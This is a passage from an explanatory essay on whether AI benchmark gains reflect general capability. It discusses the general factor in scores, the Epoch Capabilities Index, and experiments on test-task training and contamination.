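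Finally, each side writes down what it will concede. If the new model wins 27 matches or more, the sceptic accepts that the model's improvement extends to games nobody prepared it for. If it wins fewer, the developer stops citing the model's benchmark scores as proof that it learns new games much better. Neither side has to concede anything about contract law or chemistry, which would need separate tests. If the results are public, the organiser can use the 40 games only once. Lunt expects his own invented games to end up in later models' training data, and after that a good score on them could come from practice.

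## What it shows that benchmark scores rise together

People who argue about progress usually start from the scores that developers publish, not from a test that both sides have agreed on. When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, for example, its table of results put the model ahead on nineteen benchmarks. A general gain in capability could explain a lead that wide, but so could preparing the model for each kind of task separately.

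Epoch AI collects scores like these in a public database. Its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks using *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, 0.68 for two of different kinds, and 0.73 for all pairs together. So a model's place in a maths ranking predicts its place in a coding ranking nearly as well as its place in another coding ranking would.

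Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's data for one set of software tasks runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI also warns that many of the correlations are based on only a few models, which were not chosen at random.

### How a general factor comes out of a table of scores

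*Principal component analysis* summarises a large table of scores in a few numbers per model. The analyst first puts all the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each has a variance of 1. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

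With two benchmarks, say maths and coding, one can do this by hand. If their correlation *r* is positive, the first component is their sum, with equal weights, and its variance is 1 + *r*. The second is their difference, with a variance of 1 − *r*. The total is 2, so at a correlation of 0.75 the first component accounts for 1.75 ÷ 2, or 88 per cent of the variance. With *k* benchmarks that all correlate equally, its share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*:

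| Correlation between benchmarks | 2 benchmarks | 4 benchmarks | 15 benchmarks | 40 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 53% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 81% | 77% | 76% |

The share depends on both how many benchmarks there are and how well they agree, so a figure from four benchmarks is not comparable with one from forty.

Researchers call the first component a *general factor* if every benchmark has a positive weight in it and it accounts for much of the variance. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904, after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human test scores.

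In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham (2025) applied the method to language models, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Most models had no score on most of the benchmarks, so he filled each gap with an estimate from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which may have strengthened any existing pattern. The first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark.

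Burnham then compared the components with those he got from random numbers in a table of the same shape. Only the first clearly stood out from the random ones. The second was borderline. It had positive weights for benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights for vision and advanced maths. He was unsure what to call it until a colleague saw the weights and said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

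### One shared ability or many separate efforts

Burnham offers two explanations of the general factor. In what he calls the *deep* world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the *contingent* world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. These abilities rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them.

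Case-by-case engineering and general capability both have precedents. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict loosely selected web text and then outperformed specialised programs at one language task after another. Burnham concludes that benchmark scores look roughly the same whichever one drives progress.

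A short calculation shows why. Start with the contingent world in its purest form. Developer *i* spends an amount of work *b* on every task, and work on a task raises the score on that task only. Each score also has some random noise *e*, which is independent of the budget and of the noise on other tasks:

score of model *i* on task *j* = *b*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *j*)

Some developers have larger budgets than others, so *b* has a variance across models, Var(*b*). The noise has a variance of σ². Two tasks share the budget but none of the noise, so their covariance, the extent to which they vary together, is Var(*b*). Each score on its own has a variance of Var(*b*) + σ². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance of a single score:

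correlation = Var(*b*) ÷ (Var(*b*) + σ²)

If the budget has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. With 15 such tasks, the first principal component accounts for 77 per cent of the variance, and all its weights are positive and equal. An analyst would find a strong general factor even though practice on one task never helps with another.

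In the deep world, *b* stands for the model's general ability instead of its developer's budget. The rest of the equation is the same, and so are the correlations and the components. The two worlds differ when a developer does extra work on coding alone. In the contingent world only the coding score rises, while in the deep world the work either raises every score or does nothing. Experiments that vary what a model is trained on can therefore separate the two accounts, but a table of finished models' scores can't.

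Psychologists reached a similar impasse a century ago. Spearman thought a general mental energy caused the correlations he found between test scores. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations could also arise if the mind contained many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a random sample of them. Two tests would correlate because their samples overlapped. If every test drew on three quarters of the abilities, any two tests would correlate at 0.75, again with no general ability. Krakauer likewise distinguishes a general factor as a statistical regularity, which is well established in people, from a general factor as a cause, which psychologists still dispute.

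Thomson's theory, in which tests share abilities, is less extreme than Burnham's contingent world and may be a better guide to language models. If training on legal documents makes a model better at keeping track of a long text, the model may also improve at reading a large computer program. That would be a general gain, even without a single ability behind everything. People who argue for general gains therefore need to show only that abilities overlap enough for training to carry over, not that the deep account is right.

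Burnham thinks the Claude component is a bit of evidence for the contingent account. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out software work over many steps, and its models were strong at that without being exceptional at advanced maths. If one ability determined performance on every task, a developer's priorities shouldn't produce this difference. He is right to give this evidence little weight, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise, and he and his colleague worked out what it meant only after seeing its weights. A model could also specialise by a few points even if much of what it learned in one area carried over to others. Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though he notes that they might spend that money even if such training generalised very well.

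The answer affects forecasts more than today's scores. In a contingent world, Burnham expects models to keep improving across the board as long as developers can afford the data and computing power, but developers will have to pay for each improvement on each benchmark.

### Attempts to find out what the factor is

Some researchers have tried to learn more from the scores themselves. In the largest of these studies, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) examined 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They nevertheless preferred to call it achievement, because it resembled *crystallised intelligence*, the psychologists' term for acquired knowledge and skill. They found little sign of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. With 591 models, the correlations are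 unlikely to be due to chance, but a large sample doesn't help to show whether they come from a shared ability or a shared budget.

Model size is one measurable candidate for the common cause. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Standard factor analysis produced a dominant factor that seemed to reflect little more than model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. In this model the dominant factor disappeared. The model also described the data more simply than standard factor analysis, and it predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to better than an established method that extracts abilities from benchmark scores by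 principal component analysis.

Size doesn't fit neatly into either of Burnham's accounts. A developer who trains a larger network on the same broad text hasn't worked on any particular task, so an improvement across many tasks would be a general gain. But the larger network may only have learned more separate things. It is also unclear how much size explains the scores of the most advanced models. Size will affect scores more on a leaderboard that includes both very small and very large models than in a comparison of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where differences in later training may matter more.

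Release date is another possible explanation, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer took 19 models with complete scores on five well-known benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model lay above or below the line. The component's share fell to 77 per cent, and all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, so release date alone does not explain the general factor. But some developers have more money, data and staff than others at any given date, and these differences could also produce the remaining correlations.

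Krakauer's most striking claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
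| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He takes the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, and links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If he is right, developers are now improving abilities one by one, which fits the contingent account.

Four models are far too few to show this. With a sample of four, an observed correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm the change statistically. When he added the models to the sample one by one instead of splitting them up, the first component's share on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90 per cent. It did fall from a peak of 95.5 to 93.3 per cent.

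The share can also fall without any specialisation. Models released close together, with scores near the top of an old test, don't differ much in overall level, so Var(*b*) in the formula above is smaller while the noise stays the same. With a noise variance of 1, a Var(*b*) of 9 gives a correlation of 0.90, and a Var(*b*) of 0.75 gives 0.43. These correlations match Krakauer's averages for the second and last periods. By the formula for equal correlations, 64 per cent on four benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.5. That is roughly the same as the half of the variance that Burnham found on a much larger set and called a dominant factor, though Krakauer describes the factor as in decline.

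Krakauer also removed the general factor from his five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that the general factor had been masking groups of specialised abilities. Most of that average comes from the subtraction itself. Removing a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally leaves scores that add up to roughly zero for every model, so a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. This alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25. The grouping of the benchmarks is more interesting, though it comes from only 19 models. Competition maths went with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic went with programming, and those were also the two closest pairs when Krakauer removed the time trend instead.

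The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative way of testing models, points out a more basic difficulty with all these studies. Factor analysis detects an ability only if models differ in it, so an ability that every model in a sample has, or that none has, never appears as a factor. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, so psychologists can pool results over decades, but the set of language models changes every few months. The team suggests that changing samples and narrow selections of benchmarks explain why one study found three factors, another found one, and Burnham found two. A finding of one factor therefore doesn't mean that models have only one ability.

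### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a number that journalists and researchers often quote. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one value per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that each model has one capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

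expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. It is unrelated to the σ² that stood for noise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty should score 27 per cent, and one two units above should score 88 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, so we can compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

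Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity. It still works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. Its predictions were wrong in some cases where developers had different priorities. It predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of software repairs and for Google's Gemini models on a test of recognising places from pictures. This is similar to what Burnham found, but it comes from essentially the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

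The fit shows that the index summarises benchmark scores well. Whether it measures general capability, as Epoch AI intends, is a question of *construct validity*, or how well a measure reflects what it is supposed to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They argued that researchers should state what the trait ought to predict, then check those predictions against the test results. For instance, people waiting for surgery should score higher on an anxiety questionnaire than people waiting for a bus. By the same reasoning, a measure of general capability should predict how well a model does at kinds of work that were not used to build the measure.

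Kearns points out that people care about a mathematics benchmark only as evidence of whether a model can do mathematics, for example to file their taxes. He hopes that combining many benchmarks will average out their individual faults, such as leaked questions and wrong answer keys. That should work for faults that differ from one benchmark to the next, but it won't help if developers have practised for all of them, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of a budget spent on raising every score.

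Individual benchmarks have problems with construct validity too. The ADeLe Team broke the demands of test questions down into 18 abilities, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. They then compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those the questions required. For each benchmark, they took all the abilities that were claimed or required and calculated the share that were both. The highest share was 40 per cent, and for nine of the 14 it was zero. These figures depend on the team's own definitions, but they are a reason not to assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

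As an outside check, Ho and colleagues compared their index with METR's estimates of the task length at which models fail half the time. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while the median for single benchmarks was 62 per cent. This is some evidence that the index measures more than success on its own tests. It is weaker evidence about how models do on work that developers haven't prepared them for, because METR's tasks come mainly from software, where developers spend much effort.

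The index also has no natural scale. Ho and colleagues could double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes, or add 100 to every capability and difficulty, without changing the predicted scores. Epoch AI therefore set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

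In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) disputes the claim about equal steps. He compares the index with IQ, where the distance from 85 to 100 equals the distance from 130 to 145 only because of how psychologists constructed the scale. The index similarly relies on the S-shaped curve to determine how much extra capability a rise from 27 to 50 per cent represents. Other curves can fit the scores about as well, so the order of the models is much more certain than the distances between them.

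The original paper gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65, so the two steps are nearly equal. The paper's formula for converting capability into METR's task length turns these values into about 4, 23 and 180 minutes. Measured in minutes, the second step is eight times as large as the first. Neither scale is wrong, but someone who calls progress steady or explosive may only be describing the scale they chose.

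Lewis also thinks that changes in the benchmarks may explain part of the index's apparent acceleration in 2024. Researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart, and since 2024 many new ones have tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers were training for. He estimates that the newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as those from before 2024, but he calls his evidence far from conclusive. If he is right, an index of general capability can speed up because its tests have moved closer to what developers train for.

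### A search for benchmark gaming

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can inflate a model's value by optimising for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in their data. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a score on it. They then estimated each model's capability separately from 9 optimised-for benchmarks and 10 others, all from 2024 or later. If developers were gaming the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more capable on those than on the others.

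They did, but only slightly. The average difference was 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's estimated pace of 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues then divided the benchmarks at random many times. Depending on how they fixed the scale, 10 to 37 per cent of these random divisions produced a difference at least as large, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

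The result is evidence against the idea that most of developers' progress comes from tricks that work only on the benchmarks they advertise. With only 19 benchmarks, it can't rule out a moderate effect. Judging by the reported probabilities, the difference would have needed to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. The data also leave out some of the models most likely to show the effect, since Ho and colleagues deliberately collected models that were not heavily optimised for one benchmark. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the paper and employs two of its authors, though the code is public.

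A larger problem is that publishing a score is a poor sign of targeted work. OSWorld and OSUniverse both test whether a model can operate a computer, but only OSWorld counts as optimised-for. If a developer builds thousands of practice tasks with simulated computers, its models will probably do better on both. The comparison would then show no gaming, even if the models had improved only at using computers. It can detect preparation for a particular benchmark, but it can hardly detect preparation for a type of task, which matters most for the contingent account.

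### An unusual test for the general factor

In his essay on the Claude component, Burnham suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores correlate with the general factor. If models that do well in general also do well on a task no developer had in mind, separate preparation for each task can't easily explain it. If progress came entirely from case-by-case engineering, the correlation should be near zero.

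He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they don't know what is unusual for it. Also, benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, so a researcher who picks a famous one may be picking a test whose scores the general factor is bound to predict poorly.

The existing data allow a rough version of the test. Ho and colleagues list five of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in Burnham's first component as never reported by a large developer. The five include SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that ordinary people answered better than models did when it came out, and Balrog, a collection of games. Their average weight is 0.25, compared with 0.26 for the other seven, so benchmarks that developers didn't report follow the general factor about as closely as those they did. This is only mild evidence of real carry-over between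 tasks, because the five benchmarks helped to define the component and three of them involve writing code, which every large developer trains for.

No one appears to have published a proper run of Burnham's test by October 2026. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* asks why benchmark scores are all correlated. Some newer tests could serve as the unusual benchmark. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduces a test in which models repeatedly play the complicated board game Earthborne Rangers, and so far Epoch AI has seen little sign that they learn from experience. Results on *Starburst* (2026), an independent reasoning test, were odder. Through the summer and most of the autumn of 2025, the other major developers kept overtaking one another on it, while Anthropic's models stayed below the level its creators regard as showing reasoning.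 Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in November. Separate efforts would produce a lag confined to one developer, but this case remains an anecdote without a correlation between Starburst scores and the general factor.

To run the test, researchers would need to calculate the general factor without the new benchmark and compare models of similar age and, where possible, similar size. With 20 models, a true correlation of zero would rarely produce an observed one above 0.44. An observed correlation of 0.7 would rule out zero, but the true value could still lie between about 0.4 and 0.9. Researchers should also report how much the scores rise. If the model with the highest general factor score solves 4 per cent of the unusual tasks, and the others solve 3, 2 and 1 per cent in the expected order, the rank correlation is perfect even though the gain from general capability is tiny.

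## Experiments that vary what a model is trained on

Comparisons of finished models leave too much uncontrolled, even when the benchmark is unusual. An experiment avoids this problem by changing what a model is trained on and holding the rest fixed. For example, a researcher can take two copies of one model, give one copy extra training in maths, and test both on maths, law and programming. Both copies start with the same *b*, the budget or general ability in the earlier formula, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one copy's scores from the other's. The remaining differences reflect the effect of the extra training, plus noise, and those in law and programming show how far that effect spreads.

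If a researcher suspects that a new model beats an old one only because it had more training on material relevant to the test, she can give both models the same large amount of that training and measure how much of the lead remains.

### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, varied what 56 open models were trained on. They use *training on the test task* to mean any use, during training, of knowledge about the tasks in a test. It doesn't require leaked questions, and they don't consider it cheating. For instance, the developers of Qwen mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining text, and Google and Meta chose the text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks. Developers began to report such practices in late 2023, so the researchers compared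 models trained before and after November of that year.

All 56 were *base models*, which have gone through pretraining but no later tuning. They had between 70 million and 70 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of world knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. To make the comparison fair, the researchers estimated how much computation each model's pretraining had taken and fitted this formula:

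accuracy = chance level + α × (log of compute, above a threshold) + θ × N

N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved a great deal, some from chance level, while the newer ones gained little and lost their lead. On MMLU the older models then led by half a point. When the researchers picked the best fine-tuning settings for the newer models only, the newer models led by half a point. Neither difference was statistically significant.

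The researchers also produced the lead on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups again removed the difference.

Their most informative experiment changed only the format of the questions. HellaSwag is a test of common sense, and ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Testers normally score both by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU vanished when the researchers took away the list of options. So for a given amount of compute,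 the newer models probably knew no more than the older ones but were better at picking an answer from a list. Memorised test questions can't easily explain this, since the content was the same in both formats.

Skill at multiple choice carries over to any school subject, but only on tests with that format. A tester can bring out the older models' knowledge by asking the questions differently, so part of the newer models' lead on MMLU looks more like a gain in usability than in knowledge.

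The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 maths problems can teach a model some maths as well as the format of the test. Suppose a newer model had learned its maths from broad pretraining text and could also use it in physics and accounting. After fine-tuning, an older model might match it on school maths but still be behind in physics. The researchers compared the models on the task the models had just practised, so the tie can't show how far the newer models' original advantage extended.

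The method also assumes that the models get enough practice to reach saturation, the point where more practice no longer helps. Otherwise a model that had practised before would keep an advantage. The older models did catch up, which is some evidence that they got enough practice.

Newer models lost their lead over older models at equal compute, but models with more compute still did better. Among the older models, compute explained 63 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95 per cent after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Once the models were equally prepared, the remaining differences in score mostly reflected a steady effect of scale on both benchmarks.

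*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, with separate practice for each benchmark. After practice, model rankings that had contradicted one another mostly agreed. The paper also reports that the table of scores became "essentially rank one", meaning that one number per model and one per benchmark can reproduce it almost exactly. This is evidence against the purest contingent world, where equal work should have left no common ranking. A common factor remains, though it may be largely the model size that Kearns identified.

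Both accounts therefore have some support. Much of the newer models' apparent progress came from preparation for a type of test, and apart from that, the models differed along roughly one dimension.

The choice of training examples can distort such comparisons. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, and its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the set. Their alternative method needs only one solved example. The model is then trained on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers, using reinforcement learning that rewards whichever answer it gives most often. With this method, accuracy varied by less than 1 per cent between runs with different examples. Maths-trained models had led their 7-billion-parameter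 base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead nearly vanished after the same training. A model trained on the answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

Outsiders can't apply either method in full to the leading commercial models, because that would require retraining them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also admit that the adjustment works poorly when a developer has private practice data, since nobody else can give the same data to its competitors' models. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice is unlikely to hold back any leading model in 2026, but the same problem could arise with newer tasks, such as operating a spreadsheet, if one developer has built thousands of practice environments and another has not.

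### Pretraining text that resembles a benchmark

Researchers at Apple intervened much earlier, in pretraining. Developers already target benchmarks indirectly when they filter web text for pretraining, because they tend to keep the filters that lead to good benchmark scores. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the researchers targeted benchmarks explicitly so that they could measure the effects.

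They used an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embedded the questions from the benchmarks' training sets and a sample of 10 million web documents, then ranked all the sampled documents by their similarity to each question. A document's score was its best rank for any question, so a close match to one question counted for more than a loose match to many. They then trained a small, fast classifier to recognise the top 10 per cent of these documents, ran it over the entire collection, and kept the tenth of the text that it rated highest.

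The researchers trained more than 500 models. When they selected text to match ten standard benchmarks, a model needed only 35 to 55 per cent as much compute to equal the scores of models trained on text from the best existing filters. To see what this cost elsewhere, they also tested models on 39 other benchmarks. The averages below are for models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion fragments of text:

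| How the researchers chose the text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| With an existing general filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model with the best scores on the ten standard benchmarks had the worst scores on the other 39. The researchers found the same reversal when they repeated the comparison with a second collection of web text.

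Leaked test questions probably don't account for the gains. In a smaller run, removing documents that shared long strings of words with the test sets lowered the average score by only 0.2 points. That check can't detect reworded questions, but selecting text to match the test questions worked about as well as matching the training questions, with averages of 62.4 and 62.3. If copies of particular test questions had caused the gains, the difference would probably have been larger.

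The researchers also targeted the ten benchmarks one at a time, using a tenth as much training text. Some of the resulting scores show how far each gain spread:

| Benchmark the text was chosen to match | ARC-Challenge (school science) | MMLU (mixed knowledge) | TriviaQA (trivia) | WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 48.4 | 25.3 | 68.7 |
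| MMLU | 47.2 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA | 43.7 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 |
| WinoGrande | 37.0 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 |
| All ten together | 49.7 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 |

Training on text that matched the science questions helped with MMLU nearly as much as training on text that matched MMLU itself, but it helped little with trivia. The model trained on text that matched WinoGrande scored 27.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. The gains extended to similar tasks and shrank as the tasks became less similar, which fits Thomson's idea of overlapping abilities.

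Some of the losses must come from the fixed training budget. Each document the researchers added replaced another, so trivia scores may have fallen only because the model was trained on fewer pages about trivia, not because learning about pronouns interferes with learning trivia. A developer with more compute can add targeted text and keep the rest.

By contrast, training on text that matched the 39 other benchmarks produced a model that equalled or beat those trained on text chosen by existing filters, when tested on the ten standard benchmarks. Those ten played no part in the selection. As the researchers added targets, scores on untargeted benchmarks stagnated from one target to five and then rose reliably. Amodei expects the same pattern from reinforcement learning on a larger scale. The text that most resembled a benchmark also wasn't always the most useful for raising scores on it.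 In the smaller runs, text that matched a collection of artificial maths exercises raised the average on the ten standard benchmarks from 56.0 to 60.4, though most of those benchmarks don't test maths.

The largest of these models used roughly a twelfth of the pretraining compute of Llama 3 8B, itself a small model from 2024. Larger models did best with less selective filtering. The researchers estimated that the best share of text to keep was 3 per cent for the smaller computing budgets they studied and 30 per cent for budgets a thousand times larger. If that trend continues, developers of the largest models have less reason to narrow their training text to suit a benchmark. They could still do so in the later stages of training, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

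### Reworded test questions

An overlap check that matches words misses test questions that someone has rephrased. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a rephrased question a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it is enough to solve the original. They call training on these duplicates *soft contamination*. If the resulting gain extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, they call it *shallow generalization*, which is close to what a case-specific gain means here.

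Researchers looked for duplicates of benchmark problems in the publicly available training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1 per cent of the pretraining text, then had another language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard decontamination method they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

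The figure for MBPP is less worrying than it sounds. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate given as an example is a program that does this. Any large collection of code will contain many such programs, and a person who learned programming from it would have seen them too. For tasks this common, it's hard to distinguish contamination from ordinary learning.

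To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. They then tested the model on the half it had practised, on the other half, and on a related benchmark. MuSR consists of reasoning questions about short stories, and ZebraLogic of puzzles in which clues determine who owns what. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

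| Benchmark | Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Rewritten duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrased duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
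| | Rewritten duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both the half it was trained on and the half it wasn't. It can't have memorised answers to the second half, so it must have learned something about solving this type of question. Some of that may have come from imitating Claude's reasoning, because a better teacher led to larger gains.

The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker. MuSR was paired with a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent, when guessing gives about 24, and a model that close to chance may not show a modest improvement. ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was paired with the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The best match was between MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of short programming problems. The rewritten duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval by almost 12 points, more than on MBPP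 itself. Going by the reported margins of error, chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in thirty. So the gains did transfer to the related benchmark best suited to detecting transfer. Spiesberger and colleagues report this exception and acknowledge that their related benchmarks were imperfect, but their title makes a stronger claim than these results justify.

The ZebraLogic results don't follow a simple pattern. Training on paraphrased puzzles made almost no difference, while training on the most heavily altered duplicates lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves of the test set. About half of the test puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, word for word, so many of the puzzles treated as unseen weren't new to the model. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

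In those runs the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. To test a more realistic rate, the researchers estimated from MBPP that a given test question has about 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. They added duplicates of half of MuSR to ordinary training data at that rate, and after ten passes through the data compared the resulting models with models trained on clean data. On the unseen half, the contaminated versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B each scored 11.4 points higher than the clean versions, and the contaminated Qwen3-8B scored 9.9 points higher. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version got worse during training. The rate may also be unrealistically high for MuSR, since the researchers found no natural duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data.

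These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the leading models' training data to contain more duplicates, because developers often deliberately generate variations of practice problems, but the researchers can't check this. They also warn against reading their work as a debunking, and describe benchmark gains as partly shallow, not illusory.

Some developers now check their own training data for reworded test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), on training models to use a computer's command line, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is better than matching words alone. But the MuSR results suggest that training on the same *type* of question can raise a score by 20 points without including the test question, and a search for duplicates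 isn't designed to detect that.

### Practice on one coding task, tests on others

SWE-bench is the best-known test of whether a model can do real software work. The model gets a reported problem from an existing project and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Many research groups train models specifically for SWE-bench, and higher scores are often presented as evidence of general coding ability. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, checked whether these gains carry over to other coding tasks.

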